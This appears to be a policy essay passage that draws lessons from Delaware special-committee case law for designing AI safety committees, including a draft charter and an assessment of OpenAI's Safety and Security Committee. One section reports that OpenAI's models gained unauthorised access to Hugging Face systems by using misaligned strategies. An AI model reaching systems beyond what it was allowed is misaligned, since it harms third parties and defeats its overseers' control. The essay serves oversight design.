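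The Court of Chancery found the price unfair and ordered Grupo México's side to pay about $1.35 billion, or more than $2 billion with interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award in *Americas Mining v. Theriault* (2012). Leo Strine, the trial judge, wrote that the committee had a "controlled mindset", because it treated the controlling stockholder's deal as the only one available. A safety committee asked to "review the December release" could easily make the same mistake. Its job should include considering a later date, a smaller group of customers, or no release at all.

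*Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) concerned a committee that was independent only in name. The investor Harold Simmons controlled both Tremont and another company, Valhi, which sold Tremont a block of shares for about $92 million. The committee's three directors approved the purchase. The one who did most of the work had earned $10,000 a month as a consultant to a Simmons company. The committee's financial adviser had ties to a bank that had earned fees from Simmons's companies, and a lawyer for those companies had suggested the committee's counsel. The trial court had made the suing shareholder prove that the deal was unfair, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and made the defendants prove that it was fair.

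Timing was the issue in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called MFW. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43 percent of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest. It said at the outset that it would not proceed without the approval of an independent committee and of most of the other shareholders. The committee hired its own advisers, met eight times and negotiated the price up to $25. Holders of about 65 percent of the remaining shares then approved the deal.

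The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, and the lawsuit failed. But the court limited this lenient treatment to buyers who accept both conditions from the start. A buyer who can add them later may offer them in place of a higher price.

For an AI model, the equivalent of bargaining starts when management chooses the tests, promises the model to customers, or tells investors a launch date. A committee that first meets a week before launch is too late to influence those choices.

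### What the 2025 amendments relaxed

MFW required both a committee and a shareholder vote, but most deals with a controlling stockholder now need only one, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*. The legislature also loosened some requirements for the committee.

| What the cases required | Section 144 since March 2025 | What a safety committee needs |
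|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse and to consider alternatives | Keeps the power to reject a controlling stockholder's deal; does not mention alternatives | Power to refuse, postpone or restrict |
| Members and advisers independent in fact | A conflicted member need not spoil the approval if most of the disinterested members voted for it | No conflicted members or advisers |
| Committee in place before bargaining starts | No such deadline | Committee in place before anyone fixes the tests or the launch date |

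The amendments gave companies more certainty that a deal would survive a lawsuit. A safety committee has a different purpose, so its drafter should follow the older cases on all these points.

### A charter for the committee

A drafter could start with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR put in the public domain, and attach a charter like this:

> The committee decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, whether its safeguards suffice, whether training may continue, whether the company may use or release the model, and whether to change the safety framework. None of these steps may go ahead without the committee's written approval, and a failure to respond counts as a refusal. The committee hires and dismisses its own lawyers and technical staff, and the company pays for them from a budget fixed a year ahead. Everyone who tests a model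 sends the committee the raw results no later than management gets them, and may speak to the committee in private. The company must prove its case to the standard in the safety framework, and the committee must refuse approval if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. The committee records its reasons, the evidence it relied on and every dissent. Nobody may remove a member, cut the budget or dissolve the committee during a review or for six months afterwards, except for serious misconduct that an outside arbitrator has confirmed.

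The scope has to be this wide because a committee that controls only releases learns of a danger late. The committee could not approve every training run separately, but it could approve a plan that sets out safeguards and limits on size and on the model's access to other systems. Staff would return to the committee before exceeding those limits.

#### Approval or a power to overrule

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, says that in theory anyone who can overrule a decision controls it, but asks whether a board would really feel able to press its "overrule button". It proposes that a potentially risky deployment should need sign-off from all four of the groups involved.

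OpenAI has moved partly in this direction for training. In September 2026 it proposed that several senior managers review the safety argument for a training run, each with a veto, as IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. The reviewers would include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This is better than one person deciding, but all of them work for the company and ultimately its chief executive. The same proposal would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. Clause 2 of the charter applies the same principle when the committee does not respond.

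#### Staff and raw results

A committee of part-time directors cannot read thousands of pages of test logs. It might need a staff of four: two people who can run evaluations, a security engineer and a lawyer. At $750,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. They should be paid in cash rather than equity, and should not be on loan from the company, because an employee on loan will soon return to the manager whose work she criticised.

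The committee's staff should see raw results because a truthful summary can still mislead. For example, a company could accurately report that its model refused 95 percent of dangerous requests without mentioning that almost all of the other 5 percent concerned biological weapons. The staff should also see the tests that failed for technical reasons and the ones the company planned but dropped.

Outside assessors need the same direct line to the committee. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for assessors' work in September 2026, including time for a developer to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but the committee should still see the finding the same day management does.

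#### A standard of proof

The standard in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and two honest people could disagree about whether the same evidence meets it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI treats that as a goal to work towards. The committee could learn from a safety case what the company is claiming, but it also has to know how much proof to demand.

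Some claims can be tested against a numerical standard. Suppose the standard is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard succeed, with 95 percent confidence. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So 300 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 1 percent, and the company would need about 3,000 attempts, all failing, to meet the standard.

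Even that is a minimum, because real attackers learn from each attempt and share what works. Nobody has such a clear number for a question like whether AI has begun to automate research, so there the standard can assign the burden of proof and require the company to state in advance which results would count against it.

#### Dissents and removal

Recording a dissent takes little effort and can let the committee test a member's judgment later. If one member predicts that users will get around a filter within a month, the committee can check after a month, and members who are often right should carry more weight next time. Written reasons also make it harder for members to approve a model just because they are tired.

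Under Delaware law, a company can protect a director's seat on the committee through its charter or bylaws, but shareholders can normally remove that director from the board without cause. The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where shareholders generally need cause. A company that wants clause 7 to hold should therefore stagger its directors' terms or draw the committee from a parent body that shareholders do not elect.

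### OpenAI's committee measured against the charter

OpenAI's SSC has the formal power to halt a release and has twice asked for a delay. Much less is known about how it gets its information and who helps it.

| Charter term | What is publicly known about the SSC |
|---|---|
| All five decisions | Oversees safety in "model development and deployment"; OpenAI has not published the exact scope |
| Approval before release | An approval right by contract, which OpenAI has not published |
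| Own lawyers and technical staff | None known |
| Evaluators and raw results | Briefings from leadership, reports on technical assessments and regular contact with safety teams |
| Standard of proof | The framework's "sufficiently minimize" |
| Reasons and dissents | None published |
| Protection from removal | Notice to the California Attorney General of material changes to the committee's authority; no known protection for individual members |

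Public accounts of the approval right are inconsistent. Сизов (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. But the 2025 framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. The contract would probably settle the matter, and at least one outside body should be able to check it, because OpenAI agreed to give it promptly to the California Attorney General.

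#### Part-time members and missing staff

All the SSC's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so this doesn't prove he thinks the Foundation has no oversight role, but it is an odd way to describe a body whose committee can stop a release.

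The Foundation could fix this quickly. Under paragraph 13 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to its models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few overseers have such a strong claim on the resources of the organisation they oversee. If the SSC has no staff of its own, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation has not insisted on it.

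Paul Christiano's arrival on the OpenAI board in September 2026 helps. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He is therefore unlikely to approve decisions easily, but the committee still needs staff to do work that one more part-time director cannot.

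The *Tremont* test would raise a further question about Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI put on the committee in 2024. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, lists him among the OpenAI insiders who personally own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker. Cerebras won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. How much this matters depends on the size of his stake. A company that applied the charter strictly would find out how large the stake is and replace him on the committee if it was material.

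### What the overseers knew before July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. Some of the people who saw those signs had to decide whether to tell anyone above them.

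Not For Private Gain gives a timeline of the incident at OpenAI. A team there noticed odd behaviour as early as May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company made a repair after a server crashed on 4 July, resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and announced the incident on 21 July.

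Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the incident. According to Сизов, its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents as of September. If nobody told the committee, it needs a rule requiring staff to report. If staff did tell it and it let the evaluations continue, it more likely needs technical help to understand what staff report. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation, so the committee may be examining its own part in these events.

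The right to information in the California agreement may not have helped. Kolter is entitled only to what the for-profit board receives, so if staff told no director, he had no right to hear of it. The information also had to pass through people who did not yet understand it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the episode mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Engineers who believe they are repairing a security fault might not think to tell a board committee.

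A duty to report "serious safety concerns" would therefore have failed in May, because nobody thought the concern was serious. The charter should list events that staff can recognise without interpreting them. For example, staff could report within 24 hours whenever a model reaches a system it was not supposed to, or whenever the company restarts an evaluation after an unexplained failure. Many reports would be trivial, so the committee would need its own staff to sort them.

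#### Whether employees will speak to the committee

Even a good reporting rule works only if people are willing to use it. In October 2026, three safety employees wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies a week after the company dismissed them. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals and OpenAI's messages about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and say their dealings with outsiders stayed within company norms.

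This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But the SSC should be concerned whoever is right, because the fear the letter describes would cut off its best source of bad news. A charter could require the company to tell the committee before dismissing anyone who has given evidence in an open review. The committee would need to speak privately with the employee before the dismissal, but it would not need the power to veto it.

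#### Assessors inside the building

Outside assessors are a useful second source because their careers do not depend on OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

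In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For the SSC, who receives the findings matters as much as access. Transluce plans to report to "the company and to the public". OpenAI could also name the committee as a recipient and let assessors complain to it if managers refuse their requests.

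Six weeks is also longer than most developers will want to hold back a finished model, so assessors would have to work continuously and know the company's tests before a new model arrives.

### Whether committees change outcomes

Most of the evidence on special committees comes from freeze-outs, in which a controlling shareholder buys out all the other shareholders. Guhan Subramanian (2007), in *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs*, studied deals made after a Delaware ruling of June 2001, which left two ways to do a freeze-out. In a merger, the committee could usually block the deal, and judges reviewed it strictly. In a tender offer, which is made directly to the other shareholders, the committee could only advise them, and judges were much more lenient. Subramanian found that the other shareholders got less, on average, in tender offers.

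This finding fits the view that giving a committee a veto is more effective than letting it only advise. But the veto was combined with strict judicial review, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Controlling stockholders also chose which route to take, and those who expected opposition may have chosen differently from the rest.

Fernán Restrepo later compared freeze-outs before and after MFW, which let companies earn lenient review by using both a committee and a shareholder vote. Many more deals then used both, but he found no significant change in what the other shareholders gained. The optimistic interpretation is that the two procedures protected shareholders about as well as strict judges had, but possibly neither the procedures nor the judges made much difference to the price.

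Special litigation committees are closer to the safety case because their members have to judge colleagues. When a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, such a committee decides whether the company should pursue the claim. Minor Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, examined about 100 of these committees and found that roughly 40 percent settled with at least one defendant or pursued the claim, although lawyers had long assumed that they almost always cleared the defendants. Directors will therefore act against colleagues fairly often. Some of the settlements may have been cheap ways to end a lawsuit, though, and the figure doesn't show how often the committees were right.

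The point about vetoes probably applies to safety as well as price, since an executive has more reason to listen to people who can stop him. The size of any effect doesn't carry over, because a safety committee that prevents a disaster has no measurable gain like the extra dollar a share that the committee won in MFW.

A committee's record can also look good by luck. Suppose 1 in 50 new models would cause a disaster if released. A committee that approved ten in a row without reading anything would have an 82 percent chance of avoiding disaster (0.98^10). The record is therefore less informative than what the committee asked for, how often the answers changed a release, and whether the committee ever refused a release that management badly wanted.

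### A calendar for one release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and wants to release it in four weeks. The committee has three disinterested members and four staff, and the chief executive has recused himself. The four weeks begin only after the committee has approved the list of tests and the results that would count as a failure.

| Day | Evidence due | The committee's questions | Default if it is late or unclear |
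|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finished model, with a record of its training | Is this exactly what customers will get? | The clock does not start |
| 5 | Raw results of the capability tests, including abandoned ones | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do? | Only the testing team may use the model |
| 10 | Outside assessors' findings | Where do they disagree with the staff, and what could they not see? | The committee assumes the model has the dangerous capability |
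| 15 | Results of attempts to get past the safeguards | How many attempts, by whom, and how many succeeded? | The safeguards count as insufficient |
| 18 | Management's written case for release, with the testers' reply | Which claim has the weakest evidence? | The request lapses |
| 20 | The chief executive's written answers, then an interview on the record | What has the company promised customers, and when? | The committee proceeds without him |
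| 22 | A memo from the committee's own staff | Would a later or smaller release be safer? | The vote waits for the memo |
| 25 | None; the members deliberate alone and vote | Has the company met the standard of proof? | No release |
| 26 | The committee's reasons and any dissent go to management and the board | | No release until they arrive |
| 28 | Release, if the committee has approved it | | |
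| 58 | A report on misuse and failures since release | Which of the predictions were wrong? | No new customers until it arrives |

If material arrives late, every later date moves back by the same number of days, so management cannot use up the committee's time by handing over the difficult results on day 24.

The written standard affects the dates too. Suppose it again requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards succeed. By day 15 the testers have made 2,000 attempts, and all have failed. That rules out only success rates above about 0.15 percent, so the testers need another 1,000 attempts. At 500 a day, those take two days and move the release to day 30. If one of them succeeds, the total needed rises to about 4,740, which takes four more days and moves the release to day 34.

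The committee should agree to this rule for extra testing before the first attempt, and ideally set a somewhat stricter target to allow for the second chance, because a company that can keep testing until it passes will sometimes pass by luck. The testers also have to find out why the one attempt worked, since a weakness that anyone can reproduce matters more than the average.

The default on day 25 is the most important entry in the calendar. American drug regulation once had the opposite default. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence but could not yet prove the drug was dangerous. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad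 linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needed the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

A default of no release also has a drawback, because a committee could block a useful model by failing to meet. The charter can require the committee to vote by day 25 or to state in writing what evidence it still lacks and set a new date within 14 days. If it misses that date too, the body that appoints its members should replace those who did not turn up, and the model stays unreleased until the new members have voted.

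## Whether a vote of disinterested shareholders would help

Even a powerful committee can make a bad decision, so shareholders without a conflict often also vote on buyouts. This majority-of-the-minority vote is useful when a controlling stockholder wants to buy the company cheaply, but it is a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous AI model. Giving a veto to a body with a public mission would better protect the safety rules.

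### How the vote works in a buyout

A controlling stockholder can usually win an ordinary vote alone. The media company IAC once held 98.2 percent of the votes in the dating company Match Group, mostly through shares with extra votes. Seitz (2024), in *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, describes how IAC proposed in 2019 to separate the two companies. IAC agreed that the deal would need the support of a majority of the shares held by unaffiliated stockholders, so its own votes were not enough to approve it.

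The wording of such a condition affects how many votes are needed for approval. In the restaurant example, the chief executive owned 40 of 100 shares. If she needs a majority of the other 60 shares, as in the Match deal, 31 must be in favour however many shareholders vote. In 2025, the Delaware General Assembly set a lower requirement, a majority of the votes cast. Under that rule, if the holders of only 42 of those 60 shares vote, 22 are enough, so low turnout makes approval easier.

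*In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (Strine 2013), the trial court's ruling on Ronald Perelman's buyout, explains why a vote of disinterested shareholders is valuable alongside a committee. A committee can bargain for a better price, which thousands of scattered shareholders cannot do, and a vote lets those shareholders protect themselves if the committee bargains badly. Strine thought they would use the vote, because large investors regularly oppose management. The vote counts only if the shareholders know the material facts and nobody coerces them.

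Delaware has changed its law several times on how much protection a company gets from a vote of disinterested shareholders. From 1994, a controlling stockholder who used either a committee or a vote shifted the burden of proof to the shareholders suing him, but it was unclear whether he gained anything more by using both. Strine compared this to telling a teenager that she can go to the movies once she finishes either her math or her English homework, in which case she will probably finish only one. His ruling, which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld in 2014, applied the business judgment rule to buyouts that used both. In the Match case, the court required both for that protection in any deal that gives a controlling stockholder a benefit the others do not share.

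A year later the legislature again let companies use either a committee or a vote of disinterested shareholders for most deals, so only going-private deals still need both. Where either is enough, most companies will probably choose the committee, which can act faster and in private.

### Shareholders gain from a release too

Every extra dollar a share went from Perelman to the other shareholders, so they had good reason to check the price. In a release decision, however, the founders and the other shareholders usually want the same thing.

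Suppose again that a release would add $10 billion to a company's value and expose strangers to expected harm of $30 billion. If the founders own 20 percent of the company, the other shareholders would gain $8 billion. They would probably approve the release by a wide margin, and the strangers would have no vote. The company could then tell regulators and the press that its independent shareholders had approved it.

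Under Delaware's definition, a founder who gains from the release only through his shares could vote as a disinterested stockholder. A company that wanted to exclude him would therefore have to write its own definition.

Diversified investors are a partial exception. An index fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company, for example, might gain $100 million from the release but lose 1 percent of whatever harm falls on the other listed companies. It should vote no if those companies' losses exceed $10 billion. A pandemic that began with a misused model could easily cost airlines, hotels and insurers that much. But share prices leave out most of the suffering and death in such a disaster, so the fund would still approve some releases that do more harm than good.

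### Secrecy, delay and large holders

Shareholders cannot judge a model without the evidence, and some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Suppose testers find a way to make a model explain how to spread a disease. Voters need to know how often the method works and whether the company has fixed the problem. If the company shows them the method itself, attackers can get it too, since anyone can become a shareholder by buying one share. If the company publishes only a summary, a court might find that the vote was not properly informed. Large funds could see more under confidentiality agreements, but they would have to stop trading the shares until the information became public, and many would refuse.

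A vote also takes weeks. Delaware requires at least 10 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and federal rules generally require a listed company to file a draft of its voting materials at least 10 days before it sends them out. If preparations start when the committee gives its reasons on day 26 of the calendar above, the earliest possible vote is around day 46. In practice the process can take much longer. IAC and Match issued their voting materials on 30 April 2020 and completed the separation on 30 June. At that pace, the release would come around day 87, about two months later than planned.

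Some large shareholders also do business with the developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought shares privately alongside Anthropic's public offering, and that five already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of stock. Such a supplier may gain more from the orders that follow a release than from its shares.

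Anthropic has largely avoided this problem by selling these companies non-voting stock. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic and have no say in general votes. Zinner points out that suppliers also have rights under their contracts, for example over when Anthropic can draw financing, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

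Customers would be harder to exclude. Nearly every large bank and fund manager may soon use a leading developer's models, so a rule against customers voting could disqualify most of the big investors. The rule would need a threshold, such as excluding only customers who account for more than 1 percent of the developer's revenue.

### The arithmetic when founders hold 50.1 percent

The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* lets a company's charter give a share more or less than one vote. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through one special share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's statement that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

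Excluding the special share would not be enough, because the founders also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million each, or 1.68 billion for all seven. That is more than the 1.127 billion shares sold in the public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

In a hypothetical company with the same 50.1 percent special share, the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9 percent of the votes. The founders own 15 percent of the ordinary shares, suppliers 10 percent and employees 25 percent. If the founders are the only ordinary shareholders ineligible to vote, the remaining ordinary shares carry 42.4 percent of all votes (49.9 × 0.85). At 80 percent turnout, their holders cast 33.9 percent of all votes, and just over half of that, about 17 percent of all votes, decides the matter.

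| Who may not vote | Eligible votes, as a share of all votes | Cast at 80 percent turnout | Enough to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The special share only | 49.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| The special share and the founders' ordinary shares | 42.4% | 33.9% | 17.0% |
| The founders and suppliers | 37.4% | 29.9% | 15.0% |
| The founders, suppliers and employees | 25.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In the last row, three fund managers who each owned 7 percent of the ordinary shares could approve a release by themselves, since together they would have about 10.5 percent of all votes. Having so few voters is not a problem in a buyout, because they are the people whose money is at risk. In a release decision, the same exclusions remove the employees, who know the model best, and leave the vote to outside investors who know little about it and still profit from the release.

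At Anthropic, excluding the suppliers would make little difference, because most of their shares have no general vote. The founders' gifts might matter more, because each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and some of it could go to charities that the founder helps to run. The rule should also exclude those shares if the founder can influence how the charity votes.

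### Where shareholders could still help

The vote is still useful when a founder would gain at the other shareholders' expense. Suppose a founder's separate robotics company wants exclusive early access to a new model at a low price. The AI company's other shareholders would lose money on that deal, so they have good reason to examine it. Their vote would not establish whether the model was safe, so the safety committee would still have to approve the robotics company's access.

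A vote on weakening the safety framework seems more practical, but shareholders would be poor guardians of the framework because they also gain from weaker rules. Voters could read the whole text, and few changes are too urgent to wait two months. The company would need a vote only on changes that raise a threshold or drop a commitment, and the safety committee could decide which ones qualify. If the aim is to give outsiders time to object, the company can instead publish each change 30 days before it takes effect.

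Changes to the committee's powers are a better subject for a vote. If those powers are in the charter and the board proposes to abolish them, founders with 50.1 percent of the votes can normally approve the amendment alone. The founders would gain a freedom that the other shareholders would not, so the conflict is closer to the one in a buyout. The other shareholders might object because they bought their shares on the understanding that somebody could restrain the founders. They might also welcome the change if the committee has been delaying profitable models. Their vote is therefore a useful additional check, but somebody with a duty to the public should also have to agree.

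### A separate vote for the OpenAI Foundation

A company can give that public-minded body a class of stock with its own veto, however few votes the body has in general. The OpenAI Foundation has such a veto through its Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting class of the same name. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI's for-profit company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

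- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

The second item matters most for safety because, according to Not For Private Gain, that article also contains the mission-only rule. If so, the for-profit company cannot repeal the rule without the Foundation's approval. But the list does not include the safety framework, so OpenAI could raise a capability threshold without this approval. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could still halt a model allowed under the new threshold.

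A single body responsible for the company's mission avoids most of the problems with a shareholder vote. Its board can read secret test results and meet within a day, and it has a legal duty to the mission. But the body may still have money at stake, as the OpenAI Foundation does through its shares in OpenAI.

The Foundation could give up that money and keep its veto. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy 2026), a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, notes that the Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent stake, so the Foundation could sell the stake and still control the board. This separation is an advantage for safety, because a Foundation without the stake would have much less reason to favour a profitable release. Bracy and Aguilar, who campaign for stricter oversight of OpenAI, want investors to hear about it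 as a risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) already has no financial stake of this kind, since its special share carries no economic rights.

Overlapping boards are harder to excuse, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit board and could propose a change in one meeting and consent to it in another. The Foundation could borrow from the buyout vote and count only the votes of directors who do not sit on both boards. At present only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano qualify, which is too few for such a decision, so the Foundation should appoint more directors who sit on its board alone.

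The veto also has to be hard to remove. Only the Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock, and it must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to any material reduction in the stock's rights. Anthropic's trust is probably less secure. Loops found that before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

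A company could combine the two kinds of vote in its charter:

> The company may not weaken its safety framework, reduce the safety committee's powers or amend this clause without the written consent of the mission-holding body. Only members of that body who have no job, board seat or shares in the company may vote on consent. Reducing the committee's powers or amending this clause also requires a majority of all voting shares held by people other than the founders, employees and large suppliers.

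This clause leaves decisions on individual models to the committee. Its last sentence uses the stricter count from the Match deal, a majority of all eligible shares rather than of the votes cast, so shareholders who do not vote count against a change. In the invented company, a change would then need 12.5 percent of all votes instead of 10 percent, or five-eighths of the votes cast at 80 percent turnout.

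## How recusal is evaded and what the signs are

A charter clause can stop a company from quietly repealing its recusal rule, but an executive can still evade the rule. Most of the detailed evidence on how executives do this comes from Delaware lawsuits, in which shareholders obtained emails, phone records and sworn testimony. The evidence from AI companies is thinner and more disputed.

### Two founders and two purchases

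In 2016 two technology founders each wanted a company they had built to buy another company they partly owned.

Elon Musk was chairman and chief executive of Tesla and owned about 22 percent of it. He also chaired SolarCity, a solar-panel company his cousins had founded, and owned 21.9 percent of it. In February he proposed that Tesla buy SolarCity, which was running short of cash. Tesla's board decided in March that Musk must not vote on any such deal but could join high-level strategic discussions, according to *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. S'holder Litig*, a summary by Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented Tesla at the trial. The board did not form a special committee.

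Shareholders later sued, and Slights (2022), in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, listed what Musk had done while supposedly recused:

- He told his cousin Lyndon Rive, who ran SolarCity, that Tesla would buy the company and would lend it money in the meantime. The board had approved neither.
- He had Tesla's finance chief analyse the deal before he first raised it with the board.
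- He helped to choose the lawyers who advised the board.
- He spoke often with the board's bankers, apparently to hurry them along. When they decided to recommend a lower offer, they told him before they told the board.
- He published a new "master plan" for Tesla, which included solar power, while the board was still considering its options.

Slights called Musk's recusal "fluid". Musk's brother, who had borrowed against his own SolarCity shares, took part in the discussions and voted. But Slights also found that Tesla had paid a fair price. The directors had turned Musk down more than once, refused the loan, and cut the offer from about $2.6 billion to $2.1 billion after studying SolarCity's finances. Robyn Denholm, a director with no stake in SolarCity, led the work. Of the votes cast by Tesla's shareholders, 85 percent favoured the deal. Sidley's *Entire Fairness Does Not Require Perfection*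 recounts that the Delaware Supreme Court considered at least 11 flaws in the process before upholding the ruling in June 2023.

Musk won because the court could check the price. A model release has no price, so a good outcome could not make up for a bad process in the same way. Slights also said Tesla could probably have avoided the lawsuit if Musk had stepped away entirely, except to give input when asked and under recorded rules, and if the board had formed an independent committee, "even if that meant it was a committee of one".

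Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, came much closer to this. He owned 28.4 percent of Oracle and 39.8 percent of NetSuite, a business software company. For every extra $100 million Oracle paid for NetSuite, he would lose $28.4 million as an Oracle shareholder and gain $39.8 million as a NetSuite shareholder, a net gain of $11.4 million. He had long told "anyone who would listen" that Oracle should buy NetSuite, according to *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2023). But when managers first presented the idea to Oracle's board in January 2016, at a meeting on Ellison's estate, he left the room.

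In March the board gave a committee of three directors power to negotiate, consider other targets and reject the deal. The committee met 15 times in seven months. It chose its bankers partly because they emphasised the alternatives, including buying nothing, and had shown that they could challenge management. Written rules barred Ellison from discussing the purchase with anyone except the committee. Employees who worked on the purchase had to know that he was recused.

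Glasscock found that Ellison neither controlled Oracle nor tried to control the deal, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in January 2025. Reynolds (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling That Oracle Founder's Undisclosed Post-Merger Plans Didn't*, lists the findings behind that decision, including that Ellison had "scrupulously avoided" discussing the purchase with the committee.

Even Oracle's process had gaps. There were no written rules until 26 May, more than four months after Ellison recused himself. In between, he took a call from NetSuite's co-founder, Evan Goldberg, told him how Oracle would run the business after a purchase, and did not disclose the call to Oracle's board. Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive, spoke to Goldberg on 26 May and did not tell the committee when it met the next day. The committee's bankers had a reason to favour the deal, because they would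 earn $17 million if it closed and $1 million if it did not. A safety committee should pay its advisers the same fee whether it approves a model or refuses it.

Musk owned nearly equal percentages of Tesla and SolarCity, so a higher price for SolarCity would have gained him almost nothing. The shareholders who sued him argued that he wanted Tesla to rescue SolarCity, but the judge rejected that claim. An AI executive's stake in a release is more like the interest the shareholders alleged, because it depends mainly on whether the release happens.

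### Missing data

A committee can have real power and still fail if executives control the information it receives. In 2013 David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole Food, bought out the company's other shareholders. A committee of directors negotiated his offer up from $12 to $13.50 a share, and shareholders approved it with 50.9 percent in favour, according to yumda's *Dole Food CEO, former top exec ordered to pay $148M*. Dole therefore used both main protections in corporate law, a committee and a shareholder vote.

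Michael Carter, Dole's president, gave the board false projections that made the company look less valuable. He then gave accurate ones to Murdock's advisers in a secret meeting, Courthouse News reported. The committee and its bankers realised that the board's figures were unreliable and tried hard to correct them, but never obtained the accurate ones.

On 27 August 2015 the Court of Chancery held Murdock and Carter personally liable for $148 million, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Finds Dole Executives Personally Liable for Millions in Damages* (2015). That came to $2.74 a share, nearly twice the $1.50 the committee had won in negotiations.

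Cadwalader notes that the banks that financed Murdock's purchase also received better projections than the committee did. An auditor can look for the same discrepancy at an AI company by comparing what it tells the safety committee with what it tells investors and customers. If the sales team promises that a model can work unattended for a week, but the risk assessment describes a model that loses track of its task after a few hours, at least one of them is wrong. The committee should therefore receive every presentation to investors and large customers that describes the model's abilities.

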